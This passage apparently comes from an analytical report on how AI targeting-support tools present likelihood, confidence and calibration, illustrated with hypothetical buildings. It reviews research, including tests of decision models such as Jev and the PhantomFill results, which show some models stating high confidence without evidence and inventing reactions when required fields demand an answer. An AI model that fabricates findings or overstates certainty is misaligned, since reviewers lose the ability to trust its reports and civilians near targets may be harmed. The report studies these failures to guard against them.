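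The reviewer should see a source that both affects the estimate a lot and could plausibly prove unreliable, so the size of the drop is also not enough by itself. The estimate for Building A would fall further, to 43%, without the image. But the image is clear and comes from a usually reliable source, while nobody knows whether the informant is reliable.

### Where this departs from official usage

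Official definitions of confidence are broader. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that Defense Intelligence Agency and National Intelligence Council guidelines also cover possible deception, gaps in knowledge and the strength of the analyst's inferences. An analyst following these guidelines might give Building B only "moderate" confidence, because each of its five sources is weak.

Both sets of guidelines also include the number of sources as a factor. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that one conclusive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. Their objection also applies to resistance. If a trusted inspector had walked through Building A and supplied the whole ratio of 12, losing that report would return the likelihood to 20%. Confidence would then be very low by definition, unless the definition also accounted for how unlikely the inspector was to be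 wrong.

The test goes wrong in the other direction when there is no evidence. If three in four buildings in a district were ammunition stores, a building nobody had looked at would start at 75%. Its resistance would be perfect because there would be no source to lose, even though the judgement was only a guess from the local average. Resetting the starting odds to 1:1 would expose this, because the likelihood would fall to 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser make dependence on prior beliefs the core of the *reliability of available evidence*, the first of their three meanings of "confidence".

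The second is the *range of reasonable opinion*. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. The third is *responsiveness to new information*, or how much the estimate would be likely to change with further work. By spring 2011, the agencies had run out of feasible ways to learn more about the compound, so President Obama had less to gain from waiting than when they first told him about it. Resistance to loss covers neither of these, since it tests the evidence already in the grid and can't predict what new evidence, such as next week's image, will show.

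The definition also helps with a disagreement over whether a nearly certain judgement can deserve low confidence. The university's paper calls it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then add "low confidence". But Hayden told Bush something very similar about al-Kibar, and Bush understood it.

To raise Building A from 20% to 95%, a single source would need a likelihood ratio of 76, and an analyst who doubted the source could hardly give it that much weight. The objection to pairing near-certainty with low confidence is therefore mostly right when sources are shaky. But near-certainty can also come from prior beliefs, and Friedman and Zeckhauser write that the analysts had no reliable evidence for their prior beliefs about al-Kibar. In such a case, the pairing makes sense and is an important warning.

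### Words and numbers

Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

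Official bands are meant to prevent such misunderstandings. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested NATO's version on 1,202 people recruited online in the United States and Canada. NATO's scale has five bands, and "likely" covers 60% to 90%. Participants could look at the scale before reading an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as a numerical range, or as both. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

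| | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate fell within NATO's band | 39.9% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| Best estimate was between 49% and 51% | 37.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% |

The first row covers only participants who had seen the full scale. Some of the others had seen the words without the numbers, and their best estimates were not significantly different.

Among people who saw only a word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. The scenario may have exaggerated this, because the forecast was about whether half of the civilians would survive, and people given no other number may have relied on "half". But the numerical formats still did better when Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered about 50%. They also asked people to interpret a forecast without having to make a decision, and about three in ten of those shown the range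 still gave an estimate outside it.

The other study by Mandel and Irwin, *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), reanalysed an earlier experiment and supported its finding that intelligence organisations' current methods don't give producers and readers a shared understanding of these terms. A combined staff also faces a practical problem, because an American analyst would call a probability of 85% "very likely" and a NATO analyst would call it "likely".

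Probability words can also imply a recommendation. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that such words convey recommendations more clearly than they convey probability, while numbers do the reverse. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) found in experiments that people trying to persuade chose strategically between exact figures and looser language. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, note that people conveying uncertainty prefer words even on serious subjects such as climate science. These studies involved human writers, but language models learned from human writing and may have picked up the same habits.

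The field for Building A should therefore show the number. An agency bound by Directive 203 must use one of the directive's terms, so it could print "likely (75%)". Mandel and Irwin found that adding the word neither helped nor hurt, although they tested ranges rather than single figures.

Stating likelihood as a number instead of a verbal term matters most at the low end of the scale. A model might rate the likelihood that civilians are using a building as "almost no chance," a term that covers 1% to 5%. Across 1,000 buildings with that rating, civilians could be in as few as 10 or as many as 50.

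### Traffic lights

Colours are quicker to read than words or numbers. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared colours with decimal numbers in a study of 104 people, about half of them students. Participants played customer service staff choosing replies to emails. An AI system ranked eight possible replies to each email and showed how well each one fitted, with a decimal for one group and a traffic light for the other. Participants knew that the system's first choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the first choice was wrong and the second was correct.

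The number group did better on one error, with 96% correct against 84% for the colour group. The wrong reply scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24, which appeared as yellow and red lights. The colour group did better on the other error, with 88% correct against 66%. There the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light put people off the right answer in the first case, and that people who saw two yellow lights decided for themselves in the second.

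This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper is inconsistent about which emails the system got wrong, and everyone saw the emails in the same order. Three of the nine comparisons between the groups reached the usual threshold for significance, but none would do so after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The number group also reported a slightly lower workload (27 versus 32 on a 100-point scale), but this difference could be due to chance.

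Colour thresholds are a particular concern in targeting. If yellow covered everything from 60% to 80%, Building B would stay yellow after losing a source, and the reviewer would not see the change. Green next to a possible target could also look like permission, because green commonly means "go".

### Whether readers confuse the two ratings

The university researchers base their claim that readers confuse likelihood with confidence on complaints and feedback from officials, including comments on reporting about the 2014 Ukraine crisis. No experiment seems to have directly tested whether readers who see "75%" and "low" understand them as separate facts.

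The closest evidence on separating likelihood from confidence is encouraging. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officials and officers at the US National War College three invented decisions, including a drone strike on a man who might be a senior terrorist. In each description, they gave one of two probabilities 15 percentage points apart, such as 60% or 75% in a hostage rescue. They also stated whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether more investigation could change the assessment.

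All four facts affected the officials' answers. The officials used responsiveness, meaning whether the analysts' assessment could still change, mainly to decide whether to wait. On a seven-point scale, support for gathering more information averaged between 5.0 and 5.3 if the analysts disagreed, if their assessment could still change, or both. It averaged 4.3 when neither was true.

In a second study, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each forecast on all three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns from question to question.

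However, the officials read full sentences rather than a one-word rating such as "low". Their answers also can't show whether they kept likelihood and confidence separate, because someone who read "little reliable evidence" and mentally cut 75% to 60% would also have become less willing to act. Making that kind of cut for Building A would count the same weakness twice, since the informant's modest ratio of 3 already allows for doubts about the report.

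Clinicians seem to make a similar distinction. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) gave them two cases in which an AI system that prescribes medicine was unsure. In one, the outcome was inherently uncertain, like a coin toss, and in the other the system lacked knowledge. Almost 60% said the cases needed fundamentally different kinds of review. In the first case, 15% wanted the system to withhold a recommendation, compared with 47% in the second. These were stated preferences, so they don't show what the clinicians would do during a busy shift.

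### The case against two fields

The university's paper raises the basic objection that the same factors determine both ratings. Good sources raise both the likelihood and confidence in it, so the second field may only repeat the first. This is often true, but confidence can differ even when likelihood is the same. Buildings A and B have the same likelihood, but one of those judgments is much easier to overturn.

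Classical decision theory offers a more principled reason to drop the confidence field. If someone has to choose now, a 75% chance should count the same whether the evidence behind it is firm or shaky, and Friedman and Zeckhauser report that most decision theorists think it is a mistake to treat the two cases differently. But a reviewer can often check the evidence before deciding. Checking the informant could lower the estimate for Building A to 50%, or raise it well above 75% if the report is confirmed, so the check is worth some delay. Checking one of Building B's sources is worth less. There is also an ethical reason to keep the field, since many people believe that a government should not harm anyone on the basis of speculation, however probable the claim seems. Courts exclude hearsay partly for this reason.

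A second rating also gives a busy person more to read, and it may discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people how uncertain a language model was. When the display attached uncertainty to the relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links, searched the web less and reported relying more on the AI, though they did not agree with it more often. A "confidence: low" label might similarly make a reviewer feel that someone had already done the checking.

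Repeated warnings can also become less useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no more accurate. If most judgements were marked "low" confidence, reviewers might reject good and bad ones alike, or stop noticing the label.

Critics of numerical probabilities worry about false precision, with some justification. Building A's probability would be 67% if the informant's ratio were 2 instead of 3, and 80% if it were 4. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the confidence rating tells readers how solid the number is, and they suggest rounding most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that researchers had rarely done rigorous tests of the claim that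 precise numbers mislead decision makers. Rounding does not show whether the judgments a model puts at 75% turn out to be true three times out of four.

Most of these objections apply more to the bare word "low" than to having a second field. For Building A, the two fields could read:

> Likelihood: 75% (likely)
>
> Confidence: low. The judgement depends on one untested informant. Without that report, the likelihood would be 50%.

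The second entry gives the reviewer something specific to check and is harder to mistake for another probability. Nobody seems to have tested this wording on readers, and it could still discourage them from looking further.

Developers should also choose the field's name in the schema carefully, because in work on AI systems "confidence" usually means the probability that the model's answer is right, which intelligence analysts call likelihood. A model asked to fill in a field called "confidence" may just restate its 75% likelihood. A name such as "strength_of_basis", with a one-line definition, would make that less likely, and the software could still show reviewers the label "Confidence".

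## Where the scores come from and whether they are calibrated

The 75% for Building A was calculated from invented likelihood ratios, so a real model needs another source for its score. Developers can ask the model to state a probability, read one from its token probabilities, or count how often repeated runs agree. They can also train the model to report its uncertainty, or adjust its scores afterwards using known outcomes. Any of these methods can produce a figure of 75%, so a staff has to measure whether judgments with that score are correct about 75% of the time.

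### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model states 90% for ten judgements and seven prove true. The gap between the stated 90% and the observed 70% is 20 points. *Calibration error* averages such gaps over all the probabilities a model uses. Researchers usually sort the judgements into bands, find the gap in each band, and weight it by the number of judgements there:

calibration error = Σ (judgements in band ÷ all judgements) × |average stated probability − share that proved true|

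These ten judgements fill only one band, so the calibration error is 0.20.

The *Brier score* is the average, over individual judgements, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judgement is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. Each of the seven true judgements adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and each of the three false ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

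Brier score = (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25

Stating 70% every time would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so the overconfident model did no better.

A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. Suppose two models each rate the same 100 buildings, 20 of which are ammunition stores.

| | Constant model | Discriminating model |
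|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 20% for all 100 buildings | 80% for 20 buildings, 5% for the other 80 |
| Actual stores | 20 of the 100 | 16 of the 20, and 4 of the 80 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the constant one gives a reviewer no reason to look at one building before another. The Brier score detects the difference because it combines three quantities:

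Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration here is the average squared gap between stated and observed rates, and it is 0 for both models. *Resolution* measures how far the observed rate in each band is from the overall rate, and it is 0 for the constant model and 0.09 for the other. Uncertainty depends only on how common stores are, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both.

### Asking the model to state a number

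The simplest method is to give the model the evidence and tell it to write a probability. This works with any model, and an ordinary likelihood field in a schema collects scores this way. But the model writes the number as it writes any other text. *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) points out that a model's probability of writing "90% confident" is not its probability of being right.

Language models tend to be overconfident when they put their confidence into words, according to earlier work by Xiong and colleagues that Islam (2026) quotes in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the models imitate the way people talk. Nel (2025) ran a test closer to intelligence work, using prediction-market questions that were settled only after the models' training had ended. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports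 that Nel found systematic overconfidence there too.

### Reading the token probabilities

Software can also take scores from the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, instead of from a number the model writes. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, did this with two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each option a one-token code such as A or B, read the probability of each code where the model would have answered, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, as masking does. Rescaling changed little for Qwen, which typically put 99.7% of its probability on valid codes. That high percentage doesn't show that the list of options was adequate, because the prompt had told the model to reply only with a code.

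Qwen was much better calibrated than Gemma, with an average calibration error of 0.075 across 33 datasets compared with Gemma's 0.184. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma gave its top answer a probability of 94% on average but was right 73% of the time. Deußer and colleagues cite research showing that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant tends to damage its calibration. A staff that changes models, as the Pentagon did with Maven, would therefore have to measure calibration again.

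Limited access to token probabilities is another obstacle. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three commercial models but could check the calibration of only one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, because the other two did not provide these probabilities.

Longer answers also make token probabilities harder to interpret. If an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 95%, multiplying them gives about 60%, even if the only doubt was whether to write "ammunition store" or "munitions depot". Islam describes a method that Kadavath and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. The model first proposes an answer, then software prompts it to say whether that answer is true and reads the probability of "true".

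Structured hybrid output adds a difficulty that these tests don't cover. Deußer and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning before reading the probabilities, and Sharma and colleagues did the same with the ordinary language models in their comparison. In the template, however, the model writes its rationale first. After it has argued for several sentences that Building A is an ammunition store, it may give the token "store" a probability close to 1, however weak the evidence is.

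### Repeating the question

A third method is to run the same prompt many times, with some randomness, and count the answers. If the model identifies Building A as an ammunition store in 15 of 20 runs, the score is 75%. This works with any provider's model, but 20 runs cost 20 times as much as one.

Agreement shows how stable the model's answer is, but a stable answer can be wrong. Mezzi and colleagues put the same questions to each model ten times. GPT-4o, given a few worked examples, identified between 69% and 70% of the attack campaigns in a set of reports each time. Some of this stability is unsurprising because they chose settings that suppress randomness, and individual answers may have changed even though the totals barely did. Still, a staff that treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted many errors.

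Repeated runs also can't test the sources. All 20 runs on Building A would rely on the same informant, so counting them as 20 opinions repeats the mistake with the online post. Rewording the question reveals more. When Sharma and colleagues restated one rule in different words, the accuracy of the strongest specialised model they tested varied by 24 percentage points. A staff could run five wordings with the sources in different orders and flag any judgement that changes. A changed answer would show that the judgement depended on something other than the evidence, although the share of matching answers would not be a reliable probability.

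### Models trained to return probabilities

Developers can also reward a model during training for stating accurate probabilities. A suitable penalty is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). An analyst who believes that something has a 60% chance can expect a penalty of 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Squaring the errors therefore removes the incentive to overstate certainty, which Friedman and Zeckhauser criticised.

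In September 2026, companies began to sell models that return probabilities and no prose. The companies call these *decision models* or "System One" models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. The first was Jev, which the start-up TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September, according to *Jev in Medicine* (2026). TypeSafe AI calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" on its site, but has not published the model's design. Hume inferred from 10,000 test calls that Jev reads text much as a language model does, then takes the probabilities directly from its internal state.

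A user gives Jev some material and one or more questions. Each question takes one of three forms. A "choice" assigns a probability to each of up to 255 options, a "score" places the material on a scale of two to ten levels, and a "noul" gives the probability that the answer is yes. For Building A, the material could be the evidence grid and the question could be whether the building is an ammunition store. Jev might return 0.75 and nothing else.

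Competitors to Jev soon followed. On 1 October, Cloudflare released Clef and the smaller Clef-flash, both built on Qwen models and compatible with Jev's interface, according to IT之家's *Cloudflare 推出基于 Qwen 的开源多模态决策模型 Clef*. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on 22 October. The API uses GPT-6 Luna and offers nearly the same three kinds of answer as Jev, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026).

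TypeSafe makes the boldest claim about calibration. Islam quotes its launch post: "All answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores." But the comparison in that post uses larger models' predictions as the reference, so it measures agreement with those models, which may share the same errors. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) reports that TypeSafe's documentation describes the probabilities as "optimized against outcomes", so training and the published comparison may have used different standards. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, notes that no public test supports the claim.

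CNews' *MWS Cloud запустила decision-модель Clef-flash в собственном инференсе* (2026) reports a Cloudflare comparison in which Clef-flash came out ahead of Jev on seven of ten tests. The examples CNews gives measure how often each model picks the right answer, not whether its scores are calibrated.

### What independent tests of Jev found

Most independent tests of decision models' calibration have used Jev, and they disagree even about the direction of its errors.

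| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deußer and colleagues, choices | 22 public datasets | Calibration error 0.028, mostly overconfident |
| Deußer and colleagues, single yes/no questions | 8 public datasets | Calibration error 0.052, slightly underconfident |
| Deußer and colleagues, many yes/no questions at once | Labels that rarely apply | Calibration error 0.168, "yes" far too probable |
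| Islam | 1,232 messages to a bank | Calibration error 0.086, overconfident |
| Rafe and Das, in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* | Police reports of crashes in Texas | Calibration error 0.023, underconfident |
| Sharma and colleagues | Newly generated tickets, emails and logs | Underconfident on almost every question |

An error of 0.028 is small, but when Deußer and colleagues averaged all 33 datasets equally, Qwen's ordinary token probabilities did about as well as Jev, with an error of 0.075 against Jev's 0.074. Special training may therefore add less than advertised. Deußer and colleagues also suspect that Jev was trained on questions from at least one of the public tests, which would make its results there look better than they should.

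In Islam's result, calibration differed widely between score bands. Answers with a score of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Deußer and colleagues used the same public dataset and got a similar error of 0.087. This shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it isn't evidence about other material.

The test with many yes/no questions resembles targeting more closely, because a staff would ask about many buildings and many uses, and most answers would be no. Jev's probability of "yes" averaged 21% when the true rate was 4%. Jev answered each question in isolation, with no information about how rarely the labels applied. Its scores were still good at ranking true labels above false ones, and Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, recommends using them as scores for ranking rather than as probabilities. A staff could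 use such a ranking to choose which judgements a person checks first, but not to decide which ones can go unchecked.

More troubling, Jev can remain highly confident when the deciding evidence is missing. Sharma and colleagues deleted the one line that decided between two priority levels for a customer's complaint, so that both levels fitted equally well. Jev still gave one level an average probability of 89%, while a family of open models with the same interface gave their top answer between 28% and 51%. Islam cites a test that someone posted online, in which Jev had to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose "one" every time and gave it an average probability of 83%, when the correct figure was about 17%.

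Porcedda's proposed explanation is that Jev behaves as if it had a third answer, "I don't know", that its output leaves out. When Porcedda estimated the missing share and restored it, the median match with the true probabilities in choice questions rose from 0.771 to 0.978. Porcedda reconstructed this third answer from the outputs, but its omission resembles the way a schema without an "unknown" option turns doubt into a firm rating.

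Underconfidence can also do harm. Sharma and colleagues ran a test that treated missing a fraudulent email as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy is then to flag any email with a probability of fraud above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly every legitimate email a higher probability than that, so the policy flagged 498 of 500 emails. A targeting staff would have good reason to set an equally low threshold for warning that civilians may be present. With scores like these, the warning would appear on almost every building, and reviewers would soon stop reading it.

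Decision models also keep no record of why they chose an answer (Rao, 2026, *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*), so the reviewer has nothing to examine. A staff could have a language model write a rationale for Jev's number, but that rationale would have had no part in producing it.

TypeSafe warns that Jev counts unreliably, does worse on questions that take several steps, and drifts when the input contains irrelevant material, according to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence*. Judging Building A takes several steps, because the weight of the online post depends on where its author got the story. It might be safer to ask Jev narrow questions, such as whether a passage claims that someone saw ammunition, and do the arithmetic in ordinary code. Tech Trenches describes an engineer who split up a vague judgement this way in a filter for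 computer commands and cut false alarms from 14.5% to 1.8%. The test used only 130 handwritten commands, and the engineer did not try the approach with another kind of model.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

If a staff knows how past judgements turned out, it can fit a rule that converts raw scores into better ones. The simplest rule is *temperature scaling*, which adjusts every score with one number, T. For a yes/no judgement:

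corrected odds = stated odds^(1/T)

A score of 90% means odds of 9:1. With T = 2, the corrected odds are the square root of 9, or 3:1, which is 75%. Lowering the ten judgements from 90% to 70% would take a T of about 2.6. A T below 1 pushes scores towards 0% or 100%, which helps an underconfident model.

The correction can work with little data. Islam fitted T on 50 labelled messages and cut the typical calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058, probably because one number can fix only part of the error. Islam reports that Rafe and Das tried two rules that were more flexible on their crash reports and cut the error from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of biomedical text in which ordinary language models started with calibration errors of 24 to 47 points and improved substantially after correction.

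No such rule can add information that the score lacks. The constant model from the earlier example would still give every building the same number. Jev gave the correct answer a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of Islam's messages, and changing the temperature cannot raise a probability of 0.

A correction fitted to one question can also fail when a staff uses it for another. Sharma and colleagues found that the same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, and concluded that each question needs its own correction. In targeting, a correction fitted to judgements about ammunition stores could worsen judgements about civilian use.

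Molas also points out that two companies may define spam identically but receive different amounts of it, so a model that gives both the same probability for the same email can't be calibrated for both. Molas suggests correcting the scores on a few hundred of the user's own labelled examples. A bank can label that many messages in a few days, but a targeting staff would have to find out what a few hundred buildings contained.

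### Cyber threat reports, the nearest tested field

No public study seems to have measured the calibration of a language model's targeting assessments. The closest test, by Mezzi and colleagues, used 350 reports on hacking groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words and often mentioned other groups and earlier attacks, as an intelligence file on one building may discuss neighbouring buildings.

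The models had to find four things in each report: the campaign (the attacker's name and the starting date), the attacker's name alone, the software vulnerabilities the attacker exploited, and the method of attack. The researchers scored each field by multiplying GPT-4o's token probabilities within it. They then *fine-tuned* the model, meaning they trained it further on correct answers for 70% of the reports, and tested it on the rest.

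| Field | Calibration error | Brier score | Calibration error after fine-tuning | Brier score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Attacker's name | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Attack method | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

Before fine-tuning, only the score for the attacker's name was better than the 0.25 that a model gets by always stating 50%. Fine-tuning made calibration worse in three of the four fields. It trained the model to give the right answers but didn't teach it how confident to be in them. In a separate task that required recalling facts about a group from its name and a description, the fine-tuned model had a calibration error of 0.91 for vulnerabilities.

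The figures for attack method are inconsistent. With ordinary narrow bands, a calibration error of 0.13 rules out a Brier score much above 0.35, so the researchers probably calculated the two measures differently for this field, perhaps because a report can name several methods. Mezzi and colleagues describe the models as overconfident, but both measures show only the size of an error, not its direction.

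GPT-4o is now an old model, and multiplying token probabilities has the weakness with longer answers described above. A current model could do much better. But the test was easier than targeting in one respect, because the researchers checked each answer against a curated record of what the report contained and did not have to establish who had really carried out the attack. On such a test, a model assessing Building A could score perfectly by recording that the informant mentioned crates, even if there were no crates.

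### Too few outcomes, and the wrong ones

A targeting staff rarely learns whether its judgements were correct. Nobody may ever enter a building that was left alone, and if someone does, the finding may stay in a unit's report that nobody connects to the original 75% estimate.

Small numbers make calibration hard to measure. Suppose a staff has verified 35 judgements that the model put at 90%, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The usual 95% margin of error is:

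1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 35) ≈ 0.10

In the 90% band, the share that proves true could therefore fall anywhere between 80% and 100%. Narrowing that margin from 10 points to 5 would take about 138 cases. In a 75% band, even a 10-point margin takes about 72 cases. The staff needs that many for every band and every kind of question, and more if several cases rest on the same informant, because those cases will tend to be right or wrong together. Ten cases show almost nothing, since a perfectly calibrated model that states 90% would still get seven or fewer of them right about 7% of the time.

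Chance also inflates calibration error, since gaps in either direction count as errors. With 35 cases in a 90% band, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 4 points. Sharma and colleagues allow for this by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores and comparing its error with the real model's. If the real error is no more than about 1.5 times the simulated error, they treat it as possibly due to chance.

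Checking more cases doesn't help if they are unrepresentative. Suppose a model gives each of 100 buildings a 75% chance of being an ammunition store, and 75 of them are, so the score is exactly calibrated. If troops come across ammunition and report it, the staff might verify 40 of the 75 stores but only 5 of the other 25 buildings. The model would then seem to be right 89% of the time. If verification mostly follows complaints and press investigations, the staff might learn about 10 of the stores and 15 of the other buildings, and the model would seem to be right only 40% of the time. The public learned what the building at Minab was because the strike killed children there. Correcting the model on the first sample would raise its accurate 75% score to an overconfident 89%.

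A model corrected on last year's cases can also become miscalibrated when conditions change. Building A's score of 75% was based on one comparable building in five being an ammunition store. If the other side disperses its stocks and the share falls to one in ten, the starting odds become 1:9. The same image and informant then give odds of 12:9, or 57%, but the model would still output 75%.

In a civilian test, Cloudflare had Clairic, its model for extracting and estimating figures, forecast daily passenger numbers at US airport checkpoints for 21 days. Each forecast included a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time, and it did so on 17 days (81%). But three of the four misses fell on a holiday weekend, which the model could not have foreseen from the traffic history, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare bets you're overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* (2026).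 An enemy who knows what targeting software looks for can create such surprises on purpose.

A staff can still collect better evidence by choosing some buildings at random for a closer look, including ones with low scores, so that the verified cases represent all the model's judgements. It could also rerun the model on old cases where the truth is now known, with the later information removed, though the model may have read about famous ones in training. The template could print the record of these checks beside each score, such as "75%, uncorrected; 12 similar judgements checked at random, 8 true". Twelve cases are too few to establish calibration, but printing the number lets a reviewer see how little the 75% has been checked.

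## Stating what is not known

A record of past checks helps a reviewer judge how far to trust a model's scores in general, while the gaps field lists what is not known about the case at hand. For Building A it has two entries, "no recent view of civilian use" and "unverified origin of the online post". Both identify real gaps, but neither gives a reviewer much to act on. "No recent view" could mean that nobody has ever photographed the entrances, that the last photograph is two years old, or that a good one exists in a database the model can't search.

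### Four kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | How it could arise at Building A | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Never collected | Nobody has watched the entrances during the day | Ask for a new image |
| Out of date | The last view of the entrances is two years old | Collect it again, and stop relying on the old view meanwhile |
| Contradictory | The informant describes ammunition crates, a neighbour describes sacks of flour | Find out which of them could have seen inside |
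| Unavailable to the model | Another office has recent photographs in a separate system | Ask that office, or connect the system |

The analyst's reported note about the school at Minab was an example of the last kind. If a template had listed it as "never collected", the staff might have waited for a new image instead of asking who already had one.

To find out who wrote the online post, someone has to trace the account or ask an agency that may already know its owner, because another photograph of Building A can't identify the writer.

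Researchers who test language models classify missing information in different ways. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) separates questions that leave something out, questions whose supplied text lacks the answer, and questions nobody can answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists the six categories in AbstentionBench, a large test of whether models decline to answer. One category covers answers that have changed since the model's training. Neither scheme has a category for sources that contradict each other, so tests based on them provide little evidence about how models handle such contradictions.

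### Situation reports that look complete

After disasters, humanitarian organisations publish situation reports that cover current needs, key figures and the response so far. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compares 121 professional reports with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from English-language Twitter posts. The reports covered a cyclone, two hurricanes, an earthquake and a flood. For each machine report, the model read at most 400 posts from one day.

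Kumar measured completeness with a list of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, access constraints, funding and sourcing. A model drafted the list from 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, and Kumar revised and approved it. Other models then scored each kind as absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1) in a report, and the average was the report's completeness score.

The best group of machine reports on Cyclone Idai scored 0.827 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, and the professional reports scored 0.821. The difference could easily be chance, and the professional reports scored higher with the three other judges. But the machine reports clearly came close to covering the same topics.

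They did much worse on figures. Software compared the numbers in machine reports, official reports from the same day, and that day's posts.

| | Cyclone Idai | Hurricane Irma | Hurricane Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures that the machine reports contained | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Official figures with a matching number in the posts | 14.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Machine figures with a matching number in the posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |

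The middle row overstates the number of real matches, because two unrelated facts can share a number. Kumar checked 25 of those matches by hand and only 4 were real, compared with 24 of 25 for the machine figures. The models had therefore mostly copied their numbers from the posts. A better model could not have found official figures that the posts did not contain. The headings made a small amount of material look like a full report.

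The machine reports also left out their own date, issuing organisation and authority more often than the professionals' reports did, by 20 to 46 percentage points in all 12 combinations of disaster and judge.

Kumar's study has several limits. Only Kumar checked the judges' verdicts by hand, on 100 items from one disaster. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which truncated more than half of the professional reports on the three main disasters. When Gemini reread 12 of the truncated reports in full, their average score rose by 0.056, far more than the machine reports' lead of 0.006. The posts were a small sample of what people wrote on Twitter, and no aid workers used the reports. The comparison of figures is more reliable because it did not depend on the list or a model judge.

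A stricter version of the completeness score counted a heading followed by "no information" as absent. Kumar reasonably wanted to stop empty headings from earning credit, but this scoring would be harmful in targeting. A staff that used it to choose a model would favour one that wrote something under every heading, even when it had no information.

### Fields that demand an answer

Kumar's models had hundreds of posts to draw on, whereas *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how models describe reactions they had not seen. Thirteen models received a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in prose, in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in a form with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of responses with an invented reaction.

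| Model | Prose | Form with the option | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

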